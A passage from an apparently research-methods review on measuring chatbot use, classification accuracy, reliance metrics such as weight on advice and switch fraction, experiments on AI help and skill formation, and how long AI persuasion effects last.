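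1. Pick a conversation at random, then one of the user's messages in it.
2. Strip out personal details with software.
3. Add the ten messages before it, because a request such as "10 more" means nothing alone.
4. Give the text to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, along with written definitions of the categories.
5. Keep only the label, so that no researcher reads the message.

The model classified each message by topic, using 24 categories, by whether it was probably part of someone's job, and by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "Doing" means having ChatGPT produce something, and "Expressing" means neither. A question about how to fix a bug counts as Asking and a request for ChatGPT to write the code counts as Doing, although the topic is the same. About 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

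These are percentages of messages, not hours. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but the sample included only one message per conversation, so a short exchange counted as much as a very long one on the same day. If 98 people each send four messages about recipes and two people each send 200 about a breakup, the breakups make up 2% of the conversations but about half of the messages. The 1.9% figure could therefore be far too low as an estimate of the share of time people spend on such conversations.

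The choice of unit also affects other studies. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an analysis of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. When a classifier checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Counted by person, 49% had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. A conversation can also cover several unrelated topics, so *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits long chats wherever the wording of a user's messages suggests a new topic.

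### How accurate the labels are

Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's labels against human judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a third-party chatbot, shared with the users' consent. They report that the labels correlate highly with the human judgements. But the labels describe what a user intended, which neither the model nor the human raters can observe. A critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human raters often disagreed with one another. If 1.9% of those conversations were about relationships, only about three would have been, too few to tell how well the model recognises that topic.

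False alarms especially distort estimates for rare topics. Epocrates, a medical information service, describes a study in which a language model looked for mental health content in WildChat. Compared with human coding of 370 conversations, the model found 87% of the relevant ones and correctly excluded 95% of the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations it flagged were relevant. If only 2% of 10,000 conversations concerned mental health, a model with the same error rates would flag 174 of the 200 relevant ones and 490 of the other 9,800. It would put the share at 6.6%, more than three times the true figure. If mental health conversations affected people's mood and the others didn't, the flagged group would show about a quarter of the real effect.

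A label can also be accurate but too broad. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied OpenAI's 24 topics to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also had software group the conversations without a fixed list, and found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil, which OpenAI's scheme puts in generic categories. For instance, "Practical Guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, a distinction that a study of health anxiety would need.

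People and classifiers may also describe the same activity differently. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks workers said they used AI for with published chat-log data. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports correlations across tasks of 0.11 for OpenAI's logs, 0.10 for Microsoft's and 0.34 for Anthropic's. Directing an organisation's operations made up 4.1% of the uses workers reported, but 0.0% of those in the OpenAI and Microsoft logs. A manager who has ChatGPT reword a new shift schedule could honestly report that as running operations, while a classifier that sees only the text would label it editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that log-based measures put too many chats into generic activities.

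### Conversations missing from company reports

Outside researchers usually can't check the companies' figures. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Guo reports researchers' complaint that AI companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads the AI Observatory. Her team combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering about 5,000 users and 52 models.

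Sexual content is the clearest example of what may be missing. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticises recent company reports for never mentioning erotic or pornographic conversations, though other sources show that people have them. It allows that the companies may have counted them under a broader heading. OpenAI's 24 topics include no sexual category, so an erotic story would probably be counted under "Write Fiction" or "Games and Role Play" without being identified as sexual.

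Chatterji and colleagues did not classify deleted chats, or any chats from people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, gave their age as under 18, or used ChatGPT without logging in. People seem more likely to delete chats about private matters, such as an affair, so these exclusions probably remove a disproportionate share of sensitive use, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

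The companies say they publish only totals to protect privacy. OpenAI describes Signals, its regularly updated set of ChatGPT statistics, as sharing "patterns, not people". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that companies' analyses often address the companies' own questions, but says that public datasets skew towards casual use. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude conversations and analyse the results, but its own staff collected the data, so the researchers still depended on the company for it.

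Public collections don't settle the question, because they have selection problems too. *ShareChat* (2025) argues that people who agree beforehand to share their chats may behave differently, so it gathers conversations that people published afterwards, but few people publish chats that embarrass them. Differences between collections are also hard to interpret. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat and acknowledges that the two differ in how researchers collected them, where the users live and which model versions they used.

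### The chatbot is part of the exposure

Two people can spend an hour on the same topic and still receive different exposures, because the chatbot varies. One may speak and the other type, and in the joint research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, voice looked better in brief use than in prolonged daily use. Some chatbots also store details from earlier conversations, so a user's hundredth hour may include references to a divorce they mentioned in a previous one. A study that gives experienced users new, blank accounts removes this part of their usual exposure.

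The model also changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues list six models that have run ChatGPT since launch, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and mention occasional updates to the models and to the standing instructions that OpenAI sends them with every message. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has therefore used several systems under one name.

Updates to an AI product can change what people use it for as well as the answers they get. When ChatGPT gained new image tools in spring 2025, requests for images and other media jumped, then settled at a higher level than before. Over the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. An average hour of ChatGPT use in 2025 therefore involved a different mix of activities than an average hour in 2024.

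How much a chatbot update harms a study depends on what the study compares. If two randomised groups run side by side, one with a chatbot and one without, the comparison stays fair, but the result reflects a mix of the old and new versions. Comparing early weeks with late weeks is riskier. If people become more attached to a chatbot in week three, and the company updated it that Monday, the cause could be either longer use or the new model. Researchers can separate the two by having half the participants start a fortnight later. These late starters would show the change in their first week if the update caused it, or in their third if longer use did.

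### What a study should record

For another researcher to compare "an hour of use" across studies, each study needs to describe the hour. The entries below are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, and the rule for calculating it | 60 minutes a week, leaving out gaps of over 10 minutes |
| Purpose, in the participant's own terms | Preparing for a job interview |
| Topic label, and the unit it applies to | "Practical Guidance", one label per message |
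| Accuracy of that label | Found 87% of relevant messages, with 5% false alarms |
| Time spent on each kind of use | 45 minutes of advice, 15 of companionship |
| Form of the conversation | Typed, on a phone |
| Memory and personal settings | Memory on, account 14 months old |
| Model, with dates | Version name, and the date of each known change |
| Use that the records miss | Deleted chats, a second account, other chatbots |

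To estimate the separate effects of each kind of use, researchers need to know how much time people spent on each, and a list of ticked purposes doesn't show that. Recording dates takes almost no effort and lets later readers look up which model was running. Researchers can catch some unannounced changes to the chatbot by sending it the same test questions every day of the study and saving the answers.

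## How is reliance measured, and is it a cause or an effect?

Two programmers can spend the same hour asking the same chatbot about the same bug and rely on it to different degrees. One who pastes in the code it writes relies on it much more than one who asks what went wrong and writes the fix alone. Researchers often use "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably, but their studies measure at least three different things.

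| What researchers measure | Sample task or statement |
|---|---|
| Reliance | Estimate a distance, see the AI's estimate, then give a final answer |
| Emotional dependence | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." |
| Problematic use | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." |

Both statements come from questionnaires in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, in which participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5. An accountant who has AI check every spreadsheet relies on it heavily but may feel nothing when the service goes down. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night but ignores its advice may be emotionally dependent on it while relying on it very little.

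### Questionnaires that mix the three

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared what the researchers said they were studying with what their questions measured. Of seven studies about excessive reliance on AI for thinking, only two used questions that mainly measured it. Three used questions about addiction-like behaviour instead, and the other two used questions that were mixed or impossible to classify.

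*A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence* combines answers to eight statements into one score. The statements, adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, include relying too much on AI, feeling anxious without it, and failing to cut down. The researchers treat the total score as a possible cause of people's later engagement at work, but any of these three could explain a relationship between the two. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha = 0.90), but this doesn't show that the statements measure the same thing.

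Some newer scales keep the parts of dependence separate. The LLM-D12 has one score for "instrumental dependency" (getting things done) and another for "relationship dependency". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) supports analysing the two separately. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 statements into loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, changes in mood and negative consequences. But both scales rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and neither measures how much work people handed over to AI.

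Researchers have also not agreed on a score at which dependence becomes a disorder. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven questionnaires and notes that neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises a chatbot disorder. He cites one survey in which 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates showed "addictive patterns", and another in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. Such percentages depend on the cut-off the researchers chose. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off, so it can be used to rank people but not to diagnose them.

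Overlap between the measures of use and outcome is a problem here too. The problematic-use scale in the trial by Fang and colleagues includes the statement "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot."

### How far people move towards the AI's answer

Experiments can measure reliance without asking people to describe it. Usually a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of sequence. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight on advice*:

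weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the AI says 600 km, and the person settles on 450 km. The weight is (450 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way to the AI's answer. Keeping the first answer gives 0 and adopting the AI's gives 1. A final answer of 650 km gives 1.25, and one of 380 km gives −0.1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' judgements, interprets negative values as a sign of distrust.

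The weight can also indicate how good people think the advice is. If a person averages the two estimates, weighting each by how precise they believe it is, then a weight of w means they consider the advice w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own guess, according to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). A weight of 0.5 means they consider the two equally precise, and a weight of 0.25 means they consider the advice a third as precise. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that average weights in studies of advice are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, so people tend to favour their own guesses.

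However, a group average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one person in four adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. If the AI is badly wrong, everyone is slightly misled in the first case, while in the second a quarter of people take on the whole error.

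The formula is also unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 598 km, sees 600 km and changes to 594 km has a weight of −2, although they moved only 4 km. If the other 19 people in a group of 20 have weights of 0.25, this one person lowers the average to about 0.14. If a person's first answer is exactly 600 km, the formula divides by zero.

### Switching to the AI's answer

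For multiple-choice questions, the simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can be high without any reliance. If a doctor and an AI each get 95% of cases right, they will agree on at least 90% of them even if the doctor never looks at the AI's answers. The *switch fraction* avoids this problem by counting only the questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of those questions on which the person switched to the AI's answer.

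Switching rates vary a lot between people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions and measured how often they switched to the AI's option in the last two. When the AI advised on every decision, people in the top 30% for self-rated financial skill switched 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else. The top 30% also became less willing to accept advice as the decisions went on, although all the advice was sound.

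But switching wasn't necessarily an improvement, because each question had two good options. If a person had already picked one, the AI recommended the other in those last two decisions. To find out whether people rely on AI when they should, researchers need to separate accepting good advice from accepting bad advice.

Two hypothetical people, Priya and Tom, each start with wrong answers to 20 questions that the AI gets right and right answers to 10 questions that the AI gets wrong.

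| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| *Relative AI reliance* (good advice accepted) | 70% | 35% |
| *Relative self-reliance* (bad advice rejected) | 90% | 20% |
| Correct final answers | 23 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Priya and Tom switch equally often, but she gets more than twice as many answers right. Both rates are needed because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from language models, also divides the rate of accepting good advice by the rate of accepting bad advice. Priya's ratio is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 and Tom's is 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44, while someone who always follows the AI gets 1. The ratio is undefined for someone who never accepts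 bad advice.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Suppose a person and an AI independently choose the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Raees and Papangelis explain that the traditional definition counts this as overreliance, since the person ended up agreeing with bad advice. The newer measures exclude this case because the advice didn't change the answer. A group that makes many of the same mistakes as the AI will look more overreliant under the traditional definition.

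### Handing over the work

People using a chatbot in ordinary life rarely write down their own answer first, so formulas that need one don't apply. Researchers can instead measure *delegation*, for example by counting requests or calculating the share of problems on which a person asked for help. If two people each make four requests while working on ten problems, the one who asks about a single problem has delegated on 10% of them, and the one who asks about four different problems has delegated on 40%.

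Counting how often people use AI doesn't show what work they hand over to it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to come up with the main argument. Researchers can classify the requests, or measure the share of time people spend on a task before first asking for help. If someone spends 120 seconds on a puzzle and first asks after 90, they worked alone for 75% of the time. But this measure counts idle time before the request as independent work, and it ignores any hard thinking the person does after getting a hint.

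### The logic-puzzle experiment

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used several of these measures in an experiment on learning. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants solved puzzles without help for about eight minutes.
2. They solved more puzzles for 20 minutes, and some could press a button for AI help.
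3. They solved puzzles without help again, as in Phase 1.

The "AI" was a simulation that answered each request by revealing the correct position of one randomly chosen object. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no help, cheap help or expensive help. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in the cheap condition and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the expensive one. After exclusions, 124 people remained, 42 in the no-help group, 43 in the cheap-help group and 39 in the expensive-help group.

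The main performance measure was the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Only some of the comparisons used the random assignment.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with cheap or expensive help | Yes | 6.67 and 3.33 per person |
| Gain from Phase 1 to Phase 3 with no, expensive or cheap help | Yes | 1.95, 1.66 and 1.32 objects a minute |
| Phase 3 performance of people who never asked or did ask | No | 3.86 and 3.42 objects a minute |
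| Gain in ability among people who worked alone for more of Phase 2 | No | Larger |

People with cheap help asked for it twice as often, but the evidence that the price caused this is weak. The reported p < 0.10 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14. The evidence that people gained less with cheap help than with no help is even weaker, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.2.

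In the clearest randomised result, people who'd had cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle in Phase 3, compared with 92 for those who'd had no help and 87 for those who'd had expensive help. Accuracy hardly differed, so cheap help seems to have left people slower but not more error-prone. However, the expensive-help group was slightly faster than the no-help group, so speed didn't decline steadily with more help.

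The comparison between people who asked for help and people who didn't is much harder to interpret. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did. The researchers combined them with the 42 people who couldn't ask, and compared this group of 75 with the 49 who asked. People who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask, and they would probably have done worse in Phase 3 anyway.

Wu and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much each person's ability changed, adjusting for their starting ability. People who spent a larger share of Phase 2 working alone before asking improved more. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of requests was almost unrelated to improvement. This fits the idea that thinking first matters more than how often people ask, but the researchers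 describe the result as an association because participants chose when to ask. The 75 people who never asked all worked alone for 100% of Phase 2, so any difference between the two measures must come from the other 49.

### Learning a coding library

Two Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on a more realistic task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could write complete solutions to both tasks.

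The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01), and did not finish significantly faster. Because the researchers randomised access to the assistant, this is good evidence that access reduced what people learned in that session. Compliance was a problem in early pilots. In one, 35% of the no-AI participants used AI anyway. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

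Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort people in the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
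| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Time spent on the tasks doesn't predict these scores well. People who asked only about concepts took as long on average as those who gradually handed over the coding, but scored 30 percentage points higher. The groups are tiny, though, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts because they could write the code themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't establish that the way people used AI caused their scores.

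Another result from the experiment shows how such comparisons can mislead. The no-AI group spent more time actively coding and scored higher on the quiz, but within each group, people who spent more time coding scored lower. Shen and Tamkin attribute the pattern within groups to experience, since skilled programmers code faster and already know more. Someone who looked only at that pattern might conclude that spending more time coding makes people learn less.

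### Dose, route or outcome

Reliance can play three roles in a study. It is the dose if researchers assign some people to have AI write their code and others to have it only explain things. It is a *mediator*, the route by which time has its effect, if longer use makes people hand over more work and handing over work weakens their skills. It can also be the outcome, as when Wolczynski and colleagues randomly assigned some people to an AI that sometimes withheld advice. Self-rated experts in that group accepted 53% of later recommendations instead of 38%.

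The role matters because researchers often *adjust* for reliance, which means comparing people who rely on AI to the same extent. This can hide a real effect of use. Suppose the variables are connected like this:

hours of use → reliance → skill

If each extra hour a week leads a person to hand over one more task, and each task handed over lowers their score on a later test by two points, people assigned to six hours will score eight points lower on average than people assigned to two. But reliance also varies for other reasons, so some people in both groups will hand over four tasks. They will all get the same score, whatever their hours, so a researcher who adjusts for reliance would conclude that longer use is harmless.

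Reversing one arrow creates the opposite problem:

hours of use → reliance ← skill

In this invented trial, longer use and weaker skills both make people hand over more work to AI, but neither use nor reliance affects skill. Each row contains the same number of people.

| Assigned hours | Skill | Tasks handed over | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Strong | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | Weak | 4 | 60 |
| 6 | Strong | 4 | 80 |
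| 6 | Weak | 6 | 60 |

The average score is 70 at both two and six hours of use, which correctly shows that use has no effect. But among people who handed over four tasks, the six-hour users scored 80 and the two-hour users scored 60, so adjusting for reliance makes four extra hours of AI use appear to raise scores by 20 points. A light user who hands over four tasks must be weak, while a heavy user who hands over only four must be strong. Statisticians call reliance a *collider* here because both hours of use and ability affect it. Randomly assigning the hours doesn't prevent the error, because the researcher introduces it afterwards by adjusting for reliance.

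In an extra analysis, Wu and colleagues included both the price of help and the share of time spent working alone in their model, and found no clear additional relationship between price and improvement. The estimate for cheap help compared with no help was −0.084 (95% interval −0.399 to 0.225). But if cheap help harms learning by making people ask sooner and so work alone for less time, adjusting for that time removes the harm the researchers wanted to find. The result therefore can't show that cheap help was harmless. The adjustment could also create bias if, for example, motivated people both waited longer before asking and learned more for other reasons.

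Most studies of dependence survey people only once, so they can't rule out reverse causation either. For example, Dagnino and colleagues found that higher scores for addiction-like AI use consistently went with more depression, but the depression may have led to the AI use.

A researcher who wants the total effect of assigned hours should not adjust for reliance, but can safely adjust for skill measured before anyone used the AI. Testing whether the hours have their effect through reliance requires changing reliance directly. For example, in the coding experiment, Shen and Tamkin could have randomly given some people an assistant that explained concepts but did not write code.

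## What can a single session say about months of use?

The logic-puzzle and coding experiments each lasted a single sitting, but people use AI for months or years. Short experiments are common because researchers can randomly assign the exposure, record nearly all of it and finish before the chatbot changes. Their results cover only the minutes after one dose, so what they imply about regular use depends largely on how much of the effect remains when the next session begins, which few researchers have measured.

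### Fifteen minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

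The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading questions instead of fractions. Each took about 13 to 15 minutes. The table shows results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group, no-AI group) | Difference | Skipped (AI group, no-AI group) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 SD | 20%, 11% | 0.27 SD |
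| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 SD | 10%, 7% | 0.10 SD (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 SD | 8%, 1% | 0.42 SD |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This removed 26% of the no-AI group and only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and dropped about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, so the better estimate for fractions is about 0.2 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36). The evidence on persistence is weaker, since the largest experiment found no clear difference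 in skipping.

Two details of the second experiment could account for part of the remaining gap. The instructions encouraged only the no-AI group to use pen and paper, so more people in that group may have had them ready for the final problems. One of the three final problems had also appeared during practice, when the no-AI group had to work it out and the AI group could copy the answer.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in this experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The 37 people in the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the 77% in the no-AI group. Both had worked without AI, so the difference between them probably reflects who chose not to use it, or chance. The difference between people who asked for hints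 and people who asked for answers could also reflect who chose each approach, or chance.

The cause of the overall drop matters for predicting the effects of longer use. The AI group may have missed 11 problems' worth of practice, a deficit that would last until they made it up. Liu and colleagues also suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, unaided work starts to feel slow and effortful. That feeling might pass by the next morning or deepen with each use. The researchers tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they accumulate.

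Other experiments agree only in part. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. According to the summary, those students did 48% better while they had it and 17% worse on an exam without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game while it was available but gave no reliable advantage afterwards, which is a milder result than the drop in exam performance.

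### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), measured brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group of 18 worked the same way for three sessions. The researchers recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) and used it to estimate "connectivity", meaning how closely the signals at different points on the head were related. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group, whose members also struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

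Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

The first three sessions can't on their own show the "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the study's subtitle, because the researchers were comparing people who were using ChatGPT at that moment with people who weren't. Someone who pastes in a paragraph will have as much trouble quoting it in the third session as in the first, even if nothing has built up. Evidence of accumulation would be a gap that widens from session to session or remains after people stop using the tool. Only the fourth session, with a third of the participants, tested what remained.

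The sessions were spread over four months, which makes the exposure sound larger than it was. Each member of the ChatGPT group wrote three essays with it for the study, and many students would use it more than that in a week.

In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it needed about 100, still nearly twice the actual number. They also note that the fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the changes. A group that returned to a familiar topic with its original tool would have helped to rule this out.

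Other criticisms concern the reporting and interpretation. According to Stanković and colleagues, the results section reports that the former ChatGPT users had the better quoting score in the fourth session, while the discussion reports that the other group did. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, enough to produce false positives, and it is unclear how these were corrected for. The search-engine group also quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that handing over more work creates more debt.

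The researchers were more cautious than many headlines. On the project's website, they call the study preliminary, warn that the findings may not apply to other tasks, and recommend long-term research. In an FAQ about the study, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain damage". The study is reasonable evidence that people engage differently with an essay while ChatGPT is writing much of it, but very weak evidence about what months of use do to anyone's brain.

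### How long one persuasive conversation lasts

Persuasion researchers have done the most to find out how long the effects of a single session last, though even they rarely follow up. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured people's opinions only right after the conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated political statements, talked to an AI that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and also tested whether AI could raise money for charity. Two smaller projects from 2026 studied moral judgements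 (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) and intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong (*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*). All the effects below are differences from a control group.

| Outcome | Effect right after | Effect later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 2025 experiments | Set to 100% | 36% to 42% | 1 month |
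| Policy opinions, 2026 experiments | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 points | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |
| Intellectual humility | 0.187 | 0.187 | 2 weeks |
| Moral judgements (index of persuasion) | 0.107 | 0.128 | 2 weeks |

The measurements in the last two rows are imprecise, so the effects may have faded even though they appear not to. For humility, the 95% interval for the change over two weeks runs from a loss of about half the effect to a gain of about half. The moral experiment had only about 50 participants. Its raw index nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.158, but the index also rose after a neutral conversation, so most of the increase did not come from the moral arguments.

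Even a precise follow-up of one conversation wouldn't show what a second conversation does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued to each participant for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them and had the AI correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

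### Three paths from one session to many

Suppose one session has a known effect and a person has a similar session every day. The effect may fade overnight, so that each day starts from zero, or it may last and accumulate. Or the person may habituate, so that each session has less effect than the one before, as Kirk and colleagues observed over 20 sessions.

A simple model covers the first two paths. Let e be the effect that each session adds, and let r be the share of the existing effect that survives until the next session. After the first session the total is e. By the end of the second, a share r of that remains and the new session has added e again, so the total is e + re. After n sessions it is:

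total = e + re + r²e + … + rⁿ⁻¹e = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, nothing fades and the total is n × e. If r is below 1, the total levels off at e / (1 − r). The table uses an effect of 0.1 SD per session, small enough that many laboratory studies would miss it.

| Share surviving (r) | After 1 session | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
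| 0.5 | 0.10 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 0.8 | 0.10 SD | 0.34 SD | 0.49 SD | 0.50 SD |
| 0.95 | 0.10 SD | 0.45 SD | 1.28 SD | 1.99 SD |
| 1 | 0.10 SD | 0.50 SD | 2.00 SD | 10.00 SD |

Every row starts with the same laboratory result. After 20 sessions, the effect could still be 0.1 SD, which most people would never notice, or it could be about 1.3 SD, which would put the average user beyond 90% of non-users. A single-session experiment that measures people only at the end can't show which of these outcomes to expect, however many people take part.

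The value of r depends on the gap between sessions. Suppose an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day and 39% of it is left after 30 days, the middle of the range in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Then r is about 97% for daily sessions, 80% for weekly sessions and 39% for monthly ones. Monthly conversations would build up to 1.6 times the effect of a single one, weekly conversations to about 5 times, and daily conversations to 32 times. If a single conversation moves opinion by ten points, daily conversations would move it by 320 points on a 100-point scale, so e can't stay constant in that case. It has to shrink as people's opinions approach the end of the scale, and it probably also shrinks as they lose interest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that the effect did not rise with the number of relevant conversations.

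The assumption of steady fading also looks wrong. If only 39% of an effect remained after each month, less than a hundredth of one percent would be left after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up found about 14% left after a typical delay of ten months. The two sets of experiments used different AI models and participants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A better guess is that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. That remainder could still matter for a frequent user. If 14% of each conversation's effect were permanent, 20 equally effective conversations would leave 2.8 times the initial effect of one after the rest had faded.

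What people do between sessions can also change r. In the formal model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), unaided ability is a stock that changes from one period to the next. People choose how much thinking to hand over to AI and how much to practice deliberately, and the practice restores lost ability. A student who copies answers on Monday and works through the same problems alone on Tuesday may carry almost none of Monday's effect over to Wednesday.

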